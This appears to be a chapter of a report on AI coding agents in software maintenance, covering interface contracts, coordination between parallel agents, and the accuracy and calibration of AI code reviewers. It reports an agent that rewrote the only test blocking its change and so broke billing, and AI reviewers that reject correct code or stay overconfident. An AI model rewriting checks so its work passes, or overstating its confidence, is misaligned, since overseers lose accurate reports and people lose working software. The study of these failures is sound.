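| The function takes an account number and returns a list of orders. | The function's declaration | Still true |
| It signals "not found" if the account doesn't exist. | A test in the orders module | No longer true, and the agent rewrote the test |
| An empty list means the customer owes nothing. | Nowhere | No longer true |

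The agent could have found the billing module by searching for code that calls the function, but it could not have learned from the orders module that a clerk depended on the error. An interface owner who knew about the clerk would have kept the error and had the account page show a friendlier message.

### What machines can enforce

Type checkers catch some changes that break an interface. A type declares what kind of value a function accepts or returns, and the checker rejects code that doesn't match. In many languages, the agent's change would pass because the empty list it returns instead of an error is still a list. In Rust, programmers can make a possible error part of the return type. If the agent removed the error from that type, the billing module would no longer compile, and the team would find the problem before the change took effect. But if the agent left the type alone and returned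 an empty list, the checker would still accept the code.

A contract test records what one module needs from another. The billing team could write one that requests a nonexistent account and fails unless the orders module returns "not found". The test should run on every change to the orders module, and nobody should be able to edit it without the billing team's approval, since the agent in the example rewrote the only test that blocked its change. The contract test protects only the behaviour the billing team thought to include.

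Versioning lets an owner release new behaviour alongside the old, move the dependent modules over one at a time, and then remove the old version. This would have saved the invoices only if someone had recognised that the change broke a promise. An agent that mistook it for a cosmetic fix would have released it without a new version.

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, used an automatic check to compare how often agents and people make changes that could break other code. They searched Python projects on GitHub for such things as renamed functions and altered parameters. These appeared in 3.45% of the file changes made by agents and 7.40% of those made by people. For maintenance, the order was reversed:

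| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

A module's owner does a lot of refactoring and routine upkeep, so the maintenance figures matter most here. These figures are not error rates, because a team may break an interface on purpose after warning its users, and some of the altered functions may have had no outside users. The check also covered only the code's structure, not its behavior, so it would have missed the change that lost the invoices.

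All these tools enforce guarantees that somebody has chosen to make. If an interface has enough users, some of them will rely on almost anything it does, including the order of its results and how long it takes. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. An owner who guaranteed all of that behaviour could never change any of it, so owners have to decide which behaviour to guarantee, how long to keep an old version, and whose work to delay in the meantime.

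### When several agents change the code at once

An agent may also rely on an interface that another agent is changing. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* that 40.2% of 2,807 projects had at least two pull requests by agents open at the same time. They tried merging 716 such pairs with Git, the standard tool for combining changes. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding product and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

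Git reports a conflict when, for example, two changes alter the same lines or one edits a file that the other deletes. Xu and colleagues distinguish these textual conflicts from two kinds they did not measure. In a build conflict, the merged code doesn't compile, perhaps because one agent added a required argument to a function and another called it the old way. In a semantic conflict, the merged code compiles but does the wrong thing.

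Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a semantic conflict that could easily happen in a shop's software. One agent speeds up price look-ups by keeping a copy of each price, which is discarded when the usual update function changes that price. Another agent, working from the earlier code, adds a function that changes many prices directly in the database and so doesn't discard the copies. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict, but a customer still sees a price of 100 after the shop has lowered it to 80. This is why, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues, checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

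It is unclear how often agents' changes conflict before review. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django. In 834 runs, they found only one case where the combined changes failed a test that each had passed alone. They then constructed tasks in which one agent's change altered a Django function that the other agent had to use, and 105 of 108 runs failed. Neither result gives a rate for conflicts before review, because developers had already reviewed and merged the real pairs and may have removed any conflicts, while the constructed tasks contained a conflict by design.

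A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. In simpler tests, agents that could see the changed interface made no mistakes with new names or new arguments, but sometimes made them when a function returned a different type of result.

### Scheduling the work in advance

Muku, whose memory experiment used the same benchmark, NP-Bench, treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Before the agents start, a planner takes a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it uses. It then makes a plan in three steps:

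1. If two tasks would change the same file, one agent gets the file and the other has to put its work elsewhere.
2. If one task changes an interface that another uses, the change is due to merge first, and the agent on the dependent task receives the new form of the interface before it starts.
3. Tasks that share no files can run at the same time.

In nine scripted scenarios with simulated agents, the combined code worked in one scenario without coordination, in four when a detector warned agents about overlapping work, and in all nine with the planner. Muku also ran a test with real agents. One agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents and renamed it, while another wrote code that added up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs failed without coordination, as did all 15 in which the second agent was told only that a teammate might be editing the file. All 15 runs with the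 plan succeeded. GPT-5-Codex also succeeded in all five of its runs with the plan, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five. In a separate test of five runs, no agent edited a file reserved for another.

The plan, unlike the warning, gave the second agent the exact new format. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of telling an agent what will change. The messages in the Django tests suggest that the information alone helps a great deal. Muku was also testing his own planner, and he wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand.

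In the billing example, someone would have had to know that billing relied on the error before they could put it on such a list. Nobody was working on the billing module at the time, so there was no second task to schedule. The interface owner has to keep track of modules that nobody is changing.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a much larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the project cost just under $20,000.

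No agent was in charge. Each picked a task and claimed it by writing a text file in the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another. An agent then did the work, merged the others' changes with its own, and deleted its text file. Carlini reports that textual conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them.

This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Afterwards he still had to search for pairs of files that worked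 separately but failed together.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes, but further fixes still often broke existing features. The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though it relied on GCC for one step on x86.

Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the result for Modular and called it a "competent textbook implementation". Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises Lattner's broader view that as AI automates coding, design and stewardship become more important. In this project, other people had already done much of that work. The C language and decades of test suites specified what the compiler should do and, as with the port of Bun, there was an existing program to check the new one against.

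### One planner or several developers with different aims

The agents writing the compiler also shared one goal. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar arrangement, in which a main agent divides a job among subagents. It examined 1,062 runs of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code and found 804 coordination failures. A third involved shared files or a shared working environment, as when one agent overwrote another's work. Only five (0.6%) came from a missing agreement about an interface. In one of these, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755", and the main agent had to reconcile the two.

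This work follows a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which covered more than 1,600 runs of seven earlier multi-agent systems. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that the taxonomy sorted 14 kinds of failure into problems of system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models would not be enough, because even capable members can fail in a badly designed organisation. Muku's results partly support this. Strong and weak models all failed without the new invoice format, but the strong ones used it better once they had it.

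Dividing the work among agents may not be worthwhile. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that when agents built whole programs, using subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by only about one to five percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. A company can therefore give two closely connected modules to the same agent and avoid some interface problems.

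That option isn't available when separate developers have agents working on the same code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) paired requests that two developers might make independently. In some pairs, the two changes had to agree on an interface. In others, the obvious ways of carrying out the requests conflicted, but a solution that satisfied both existed. The table gives the share of pairs for which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

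| Arrangement | Changes that must share an interface | Changes that clash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 54% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 63% | 20% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 83% | 56% |

Messages alone helped little. The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but about a third of their messages went unread, and fewer than a quarter were read before the recipient started editing. When both agents had both requests, they usually agreed on which of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an agreement succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, though agreement may have been easier to reach in easier cases.

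Agents working in turn sometimes undid each other's work. When the second agent could see the history of earlier edits, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when it could not. Based on the transcripts, Mediratta and colleagues think agents often compared an earlier edit with their own request and mistook it for a failed attempt. A human interface owner might make the same mistake, but could ask the other developer what the edit was for.

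*Claim Plane* (2026) calls such a clash an authority conflict, because two workers hold incompatible claims to the same interface before either has changed any code. Git cannot detect a conflict at that stage.

### Whether interfaces suit agents or people

The case for agents is that a well-specified interface lets them work without reading much code outside their own module, and lets automated tests check whether the module still does what it should. The compiler shows how far agents can get when the specification and tests are good. An agent could also do much of an interface owner's routine work, such as searching for dependent modules and drafting contract tests.

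The case for having people own interfaces is that an interface is also an agreement between teams that want different things. The web team wants the account page to load without errors, and the billing team wants to hear about every missing account. A contract test can enforce whatever they agree on, but it can't determine whether the agreement is still good when the shop's needs change.

When two developers' requests clash, agents can sometimes find a solution that satisfies both. Mediratta and colleagues gave one agent both requests and their tests, and it satisfied both requests in 98% of the clashing pairs. Two agents that each had only their own request and its tests did so in 38%. But every pair in the benchmark had a solution that satisfied both developers. An interface owner also has to deal with requests that can't be reconcilied or would take too much work to reconcile, and none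 of these studies includes such requests.

Such a case would be hard to score, because no test can determine which team should give way. An agent could set out the options and their drawbacks for whoever makes the decision. If the billing team has to wait three months for a change it needs, its manager will want to raise that with someone who has the authority to reconsider.

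## What AI code reviewers find and what they miss

An interface owner can refuse a change that breaks a promise only if somebody notices the break in time. Teams leave that mostly to reviewers, whose work serves four purposes. In the online shop, a reviewer looks for faults, such as a customer still getting two receipts in some cases. She checks that the change does what the shop asked for. She keeps the design coherent, for instance by objecting when a colleague adds a second way to format prices. Her review also spreads knowledge, because a second person then knows how the new code works.

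An AI reviewer may serve one purpose well and another badly. Most studies measure only the first, finding faults.

### How an AI reviewer works

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, describe the usual steps, which typically begin when somebody opens a pull request:

1. The tool gathers context, such as the changed lines, the code around them, and a map of which parts of the project depend on which.
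2. A language model reads this material and lists possible problems.
3. Some tools then filter out likely false alarms or rank the findings by severity.
4. The tool posts its comments, either as a summary or next to the lines they concern.

The first step limits all the others. A model given only the orders module could not have detected that the change would lose invoices.

### Precision and recall

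Suppose a change to the receipts module contains five faults, and an AI reviewer posts six comments. Three comments each point out a different fault, and the other three are mistaken. The reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that are right) is 3/6, or 50%, and its recall (the share of the faults it found) is 3/5, or 60%.

A reviewer can score well on either precision or recall and still be of little use. One that objected to every line would have perfect recall but waste engineers' time on false alarms, while one that reported a single obvious fault would have perfect precision but miss the rest. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because someone has to know which faults the code contains.

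### How many faults AI reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) solved that problem by having AI reviewers read the original changes in 174 past pull requests from open-source Python projects, each linked to a fault that developers later fixed. Four models reviewed each change in a single pass, and again with a step in which the model criticised and revised its own review. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, also took part. Three other models judged whether any comment identified the known fault.

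The best two systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with the revision step, each found about a third of the faults, give or take about seven percentage points. They found nearly half of the most serious faults and about a quarter of the medium ones. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the faults, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged this tool by reading its comments would probably be satisfied, because the comments don't show which faults it missed.

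Revision raised both the share of faults found and the share of useful comments for every model. In the benchmark's first version, *CR-Bench* (2026), revision had increased both the faults found and the noise. GPT-5.2 has had several successors, so current reviewers may do better than a third.

The projects had merged all these changes, so any human reviewers had missed the faults or let them through. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers catch the problems that human reviewers do raise. They turned each human comment into a test and gave the pull request to an AI reviewer. A separate coding agent then revised the code as the AI review advised, and they ran the test on the result. Four tools (PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex) together solved only about 40% of the tasks.

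Some failures were disagreements about how to fix a problem. In one project, a human reviewer wanted to remove a 200-character limit on a field because somebody might need more. Claude Code noticed the limit too, but proposed raising it to 400 or documenting it, which did not pass the test. The AI reviewers also earned no credit for valid comments that the humans had not made. The two benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers overlook most of the problems people find but also catch some that people miss, which is a good reason to use both AI and human reviewers.

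*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) gives some idea of why models miss faults when they read code. It tested 14 models on finding violations such as memory errors and endless loops. In 44% of the misses, the model's reasoning left out the inputs that would trigger the fault. In another 27%, the model described the fault correctly but then rejected it. More context would not help in the second case, because the model already had the information it needed.

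### Reviews of agents' instruction files

AI reviewers get their weakest results on instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files in 468 pull requests and checked that each was well founded. They then ran three AI reviewers on the 446 pull requests they could reconstruct, which contained 1,912 of the concerns.

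| Reviewer | Concerns raised | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |
| At least one of the three | 132 | 6.9% |

Each tool had access to the whole project and a trimmed version history, but not to the web. Each ran once, and two people judged whether its review raised the same concern as the original reviewer. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for other valid points, so a review that missed the original concern could still have been useful.

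These percentages do not apply to ordinary code. Yang and colleagues note that single tools reached 20% to 32% on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and that the strongest tool scored 73% to 77% on a benchmark from the company Martian. The difference suggests that recall depends heavily on which faults a benchmark counts.

A reviewer can check a claim about code by running or at least compiling it, but can't do that with a sentence such as "wait ten seconds before resending". The tools did a little better on commands that would not run and on outdated facts. They found none of the 38 cases in which a project memory file mentioned something that had never existed, and one tool praised a file for correctly avoiding an old folder that had never existed. They raised one of the 146 objections that a rule was too trivial to include. Agents follow these files readily, so a team that relies on an AI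 reviewer alone to check them may be leaving them almost unreviewed.

### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer can also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked whether each solution met the requirement. The models could not run tests. The researchers asked in three ways: for a yes or no, for a verdict with an explanation, and for a verdict with an explanation and a corrected version of any code the model rejected.

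The table gives results for three of the models on one set of tasks, HumanEval. The first number in each cell is the share of correct solutions the model rejected, and the second is the share of faulty ones it accepted.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26% / 2% | 26% / 2% | 26% / 9% |
| With explanation | 59% / 0% | 34% / 1% | 23% / 7% |
| With explanation and fix | 73% / 0% | 36% / 1% | 34% / 5% |

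Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict and propose a fix nearly tripled its false rejections, presumably because asking for a fix suggests that something is wrong. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for false rejections and found that 48% described a logic error that did not exist and 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

False rejections do more harm when most changes are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty. At GPT-4o's yes-or-no rates, the reviewer would reject 9.8 faulty changes and 23.6 correct ones on average, so the precision of its rejections would be

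9.8 / (9.8 + 23.6) ≈ 29%.

With the longest prompt, the AI reviewer would reject all 10 faulty changes and about 66 correct ones, and its precision would fall to 13%. An engineer who finds that seven of eight rejections are wrong will soon stop reading them.

The percentages are of little use for choosing a tool today because the models are old and were tested on short exercises rather than pull requests. The effect of the prompt is still worth testing on newer models. Jin and Chen also propose running tests on both the original code and the model's proposed fix, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the original code already passes, the model's objection was probably unfounded.

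### What developers do with the comments

Two large studies of public projects seem to conflict on how often developers accept AI comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. People or agents had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comment threads as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Developers in those projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

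The studies measured different things. Anyone on the project can mark a thread as resolved, including someone who disagrees with the comment and wants it out of the way. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the suggested change appeared in the code, which is better evidence of acceptance but leaves out good comments that didn't propose code. Developers may also accept a suggestion partly because it comes from a colleague, so the gap between 16.6% and 56.5% may not be entirely due to quality.

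Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 unresolved threads in which developers had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but had not marked the thread as resolved. In 67, the comment was wrong. The most common objection, in 112 threads, was that the code was intentional. For example, an agent reported that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that the team wanted this. An AI reviewer could avoid some of these objections if the project memory recorded the reasons for such decisions.

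### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer who misreads a requirement in the same way as the author will approve the result. For example, if one model both writes and reviews the code for an "expired" order status, and assumes the status covers only late payments, it may not notice that the code leaves out refunds.

AI reviewers often review code written by the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents. About 249,000 of these received an AI review, and in 208,145 cases the same product had written the change. A product can use different models for writing and reviewing, so the number of changes reviewed by the model that wrote them may be lower.

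A model may be too lenient when it reviews its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5% on the benchmark's measure, though the tasks were not about code. Reviewing in a new session, where the code is presented as someone else's, should remove most of the effect. There is less evidence that models recognise and favour their own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of this was a preference for code with documentation, and it was no longer significant once the researchers made the styles uniform.

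The other problem is that the reviewing model can have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the code, and starting a new session does not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models, so replacing both author and reviewer with better models might make their remaining mistakes more alike. In BOBA-Bench, too, different agents often failed first on the same request.

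Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, then compared reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions with reviews by other models. Two Opus 4.6 reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus 4.6 review and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

That does not prove that the difference between the models helped. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may just be a better reviewer, and a cheap model from another company did no better than the author's own. Song's records are also incomplete. He excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and he has no raw output for the other same-model reviews. Using a different, equally strong model as reviewer is a sensible precaution, but there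 is still little evidence for it.

### What human reviewers catch

None of these studies counted the faults that people found in the same changes, so they don't show whether human reviewers would find more or less than a third. The result would also depend on the reviewer. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label 60 AI comments, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, so even experts often disagree about what a good comment is.

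Human review is also less thorough than its role suggests. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which 64.7% of pull requests drew no comments and 18% drew only "looks good to me". When reviewers comment, about three quarters of their comments concern readability, naming and structure, and the rest concern faults in what the code does. Reviewers who approve without comment may have read the code carefully, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

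Reviewers also have little time. Cynthia and colleagues cite estimates that developers spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. If the amount of code per engineer grew eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, reading it with the same care would take 32 to 48 hours a week. Studies summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that most pull requests by agents get no review. For those changes, an AI reviewer that finds a third of the faults is an improvement, as long as the team does not treat a lack of comments as approval.

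### Purpose, design and shared knowledge

AI reviewers are most useful for finding faults. They are much less reliable at checking that a change does what it is meant to do. Jin and Chen's models often got this wrong even when given the whole requirement, and a pull request seldom contains all of it. The agent that lost the invoices had done what the manager asked, which was to get rid of an ugly error message, so a reviewer that compared the change with the request would have found that they matched.

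The evidence on design is indirect but mostly unfavourable. AI reviewers often objected to developers' deliberate choices, and they rarely questioned whether an instruction should exist. Zhong and colleagues also found that code grew more in size and complexity after developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than after they adopted suggestions from people. Some of that growth may be worthwhile, since a check for a missing value adds a branch. These studies did not plant known design faults, such as a second way to format prices, which would have tested design review properly.

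Code review can also spread knowledge within a team. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had done something, explained the project's conventions and discussed tests. When an AI reviewer started a conversation, the conversation ended with that first comment 85% to 87% of the time. If an AI reviewer replaces the colleague who used to review the receipts module, only the author knows the new code, or perhaps nobody does if an agent wrote it. People might still learn about the module from an AI reviewer's comments, but none of these studies tested what anyone had learned.

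## Whether AI reviewers say what they did not understand

When an AI reviewer leaves no comment on a change, it may have checked everything and found nothing wrong, or it may not have read the file with the fault. The engineer deciding whether to merge needs to know which. A good human reviewer would tell her that he had checked the database code but didn't know how the billing module used it, and that she should ask the module's owner.

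An AI reviewer might have to disclose at least five kinds of limits.

| Limit | Example from the online shop | What can report it |
|---|---|---|
| A file it did not read | The change replaces a library, and the tool skips the file that lists libraries. | The software that runs the model |
| Code it read but did not run | It read the new rule for resending receipts but ran no test. | The software |
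| Missing context | It never saw the billing module, which relies on the "not found" error. | The software can list what it supplied, but only the model can report that something relevant seems to be missing. |
| Unknown intent | The change delays receipts by five seconds, and nobody recorded whether that is acceptable. | The model |
| Reasoning it could not complete | It could not work out what happens if two payments arrive at once. | The model |

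### What the software can report for certain

The review software logs the files it supplies to the model and the commands it runs, so it can reliably report skipped files and failed tools, whatever the model writes. GitHub's documentation for Copilot code review describes limits of this kind. Copilot does not review log files, SVG images or dependency files such as package.json, which lists the outside code a program uses. It gathers context from the whole project through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs. If that service is unavailable or the job fails, Copilot still produces a review, but without the wider context.

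GitHub does not say there whether the review itself mentions a skipped file or a failed job. An engineer who has not read the documentation could therefore mistake a reduced review for a full one. The overview comment on each pull request shows whether Copilot used its "Lite" or "Balanced" level of effort, so it would be a natural place for such notices.

A log shows that a file was in the context window, but not whether the model used it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers also show their evidence, tool output and a calibrated confidence. Otherwise, when a reviewer warns of a race condition, an engineer has to repeat the analysis to check whether it exists. Even a full record can't reveal a gap that the model failed to detect. The team depends on the model's own confidence estimate for limits that only the model can report.

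### Calibration and how to measure it

A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 50 verdicts at 90% confidence and 35 are right, its accuracy is 70%, which is 20 percentage points below its stated confidence.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, use two common measures of such errors. The expected calibration error sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the verdicts. If the same reviewer also gave 50 verdicts at 60% confidence and 32 were right (64%), the result would be

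0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 percentage points.

The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For the 50 verdicts at 90%, it is

(35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9²) / 50 = 0.25.

If the reviewer had stated 70% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.21 and its calibration error zero. But the engineer still couldn't have told which 15 verdicts were wrong. The reviewer has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong for its confidence to help with that. This is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A team that accepts changes automatically above a confidence threshold, as Meta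 does, needs discrimination as well as calibration.

### What abstention is worth

Suppose a team has 100 changes to review, 20 of them faulty. Reviewer A judges all 100. Reviewer B abstains on 30, meaning it says it can't judge them and hands them to a person.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 100 | 70 |
| Faulty changes passed | 6 | 1 |
| Faulty changes passed per verdict | 6% | 1.4% |
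| Changes left for a person | 0 | 30 |
| Human work, at 20 minutes per change | None | 10 hours |

Giving fewer verdicts does not by itself lower the error rate. If A had handed over 30 changes at random, it would have passed an average of 4.2 faulty changes out of the remaining 70, which is still 6%. If B is otherwise as able as A, B's rate is lower because it hands over the changes it would probably have got wrong.

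Whether fewer faults reach customers also depends on the person. If ten of the 30 changes are faulty and she misses half of them, six faulty changes get through in total, the same number as with A, and the shop has spent ten hours for nothing. If she catches all ten, the shop spends two hours for each fault it avoids compared with A. That would be worthwhile for a fault in the payments module but perhaps not for one in the layout of a receipt.

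How sure a reviewer should be before it decides alone depends on such costs. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, give the standard rule for a reviewer that can only accept or reject. It should reject a change if the estimated risk of failure is at least

cost of rejecting a good change / (cost of accepting a bad change + cost of rejecting a good change).

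If accepting a bad change is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 50%. If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

The same reasoning works for a reviewer that can also abstain. Suppose the loss is 10 units for accepting a bad change, 1 for rejecting a good one, and 0.5 for asking a person who is always right. Accepting then has the lowest expected loss when the risk that the change is bad is below 5%, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and rejecting has the lowest when that risk is above 50%. The reviewer should hand over everything in between to the person. This assumes that about one in 20 of the changes the reviewer rates at 5% risk is bad.

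### Confidence in reviewing

Kudum and colleagues tested such estimates in code review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 judged 720 patches for 360 problems in Python projects. Each problem had one patch that passed an archived set of tests and one that failed. The models were given the problem, the patch and the code around it, but could not run any code.

In the main experiment, each model also saw a warning or an all-clear from another model. It then stated the probability that the patch would fail and accepted or rejected it. When the prompt described accepting a bad patch as ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, instead of equally harmful, the stated probability for the same patch changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. It should have stayed the same, because the harm from a wrong decision doesn't affect whether the patch works.

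However, most of that movement was noise. After the researchers subtracted the variation between identical requests, two to seven points were left, and the two points for DeepSeek could be due to chance. This implies that the estimates moved by around ten points when the same request was repeated. A reviewer that abstains above a fixed level of risk might therefore abstain on a change one day and pass the same change the next.

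Mistral's answers suggest that costs may affect an estimate when the prompt includes a number the model can repeat. The high-cost prompt included the 9% threshold for rejecting a patch. In 37 of 80 cases with an all-clear from the other model, Mistral gave 9% as its estimate and rejected the patch. It never did so in the 80 matching cases without the number in the prompt.

When the penalty for accepting a bad patch was ten times that for rejecting a good one, all four reviewers did worse than a rule of rejecting everything. That rule incurs a penalty of one unit per problem, for the good patch it rejects, while the reviewers' decisions incurred 1.4 to 3.7 units. GPT-5.5 did worst, although its risk estimates were the most accurate when the researchers asked only for those.

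Kudum and colleagues therefore suggest asking a model only about the risk and letting ordinary code apply the costs. They also combined each reviewer's estimate with a score from Gemini 3.5 Flash. At equal costs, the combined system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and did better than rejecting them all. At a cost ratio of ten to one, it accepted none, because no patch had an estimated risk below 9%. A team with that standard would have had to give every patch to a person. Half the patches were faulty by design, though, so the estimated risks should be lower in a team whose changes are mostly sound.

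The reviewers in this experiment could not abstain, and nobody asked them what information they lacked. The results show how far to trust a reviewer's probabilities, but not whether it would report that it had not seen the billing module.

### Confidence in writing code

Most of the other research concerns models that write or revise code, or answer questions about it. Besides the study by Lin and colleagues, it includes *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) and *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025).

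| Study | Models | Task | Does it test reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudum and colleagues | Four reviewers from 2026 | Judging 720 patches | Yes |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Four small open models | Writing programs for 1,682 short tasks | Only in one measure, where a model judged finished programs |
| Barkan and colleagues | Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Predicting their own success on 1,140 short tasks and 499 larger ones | No |
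| *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* | Six, including GPT-4o | Multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages | No |
| Lin and colleagues | 14 open models | Fixing bugs and security flaws, and carrying out review comments (2,718 cases) | No |

All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated how often they would succeed, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In one experiment, a model received a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for correct code and costing a dollar for a failure. It could decline any of them, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it would fail half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth one. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many as before and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were roughly rational given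 their estimates, so the main problem was that the estimates were too high.

On the larger tasks, from SWE-bench, the researchers asked the agents to re-estimate their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only four of the ten models were clearly better at telling success from failure after they finished than after their first step, and models that reasoned at length were no better than the others. If AI reviewers behave the same way, reading more files could make them more confident without making their confidence more informative.

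Rathnasuriya and Yang measured confidence differently, as the probability a model assigns to each token it writes. On the hardest set of tasks, CodeLlama's average confidence was 95.6% for programs that failed and 94.3% for programs that worked. They then kept only the 10% of programs with the highest confidence, as a team might when deciding what to accept. On an easier set, this raised CodeLlama's success rate from 46% to 66% but did not change OpenCoder's. On the hardest set, none of the programs they kept from CodeLlama or Qwen worked.

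In the experiments, the task closest to reviewing was estimating whether a finished program would pass its tests. The models' estimates had AUCs from 0.51 to 0.63, so they were often little better than chance. These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and much larger ones may do better.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write that they did not know. In the published example, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, it wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares. They report the same tendency in all four models but give no rate. Allowing abstention in the prompt may therefore not be enough to make a model abstain.

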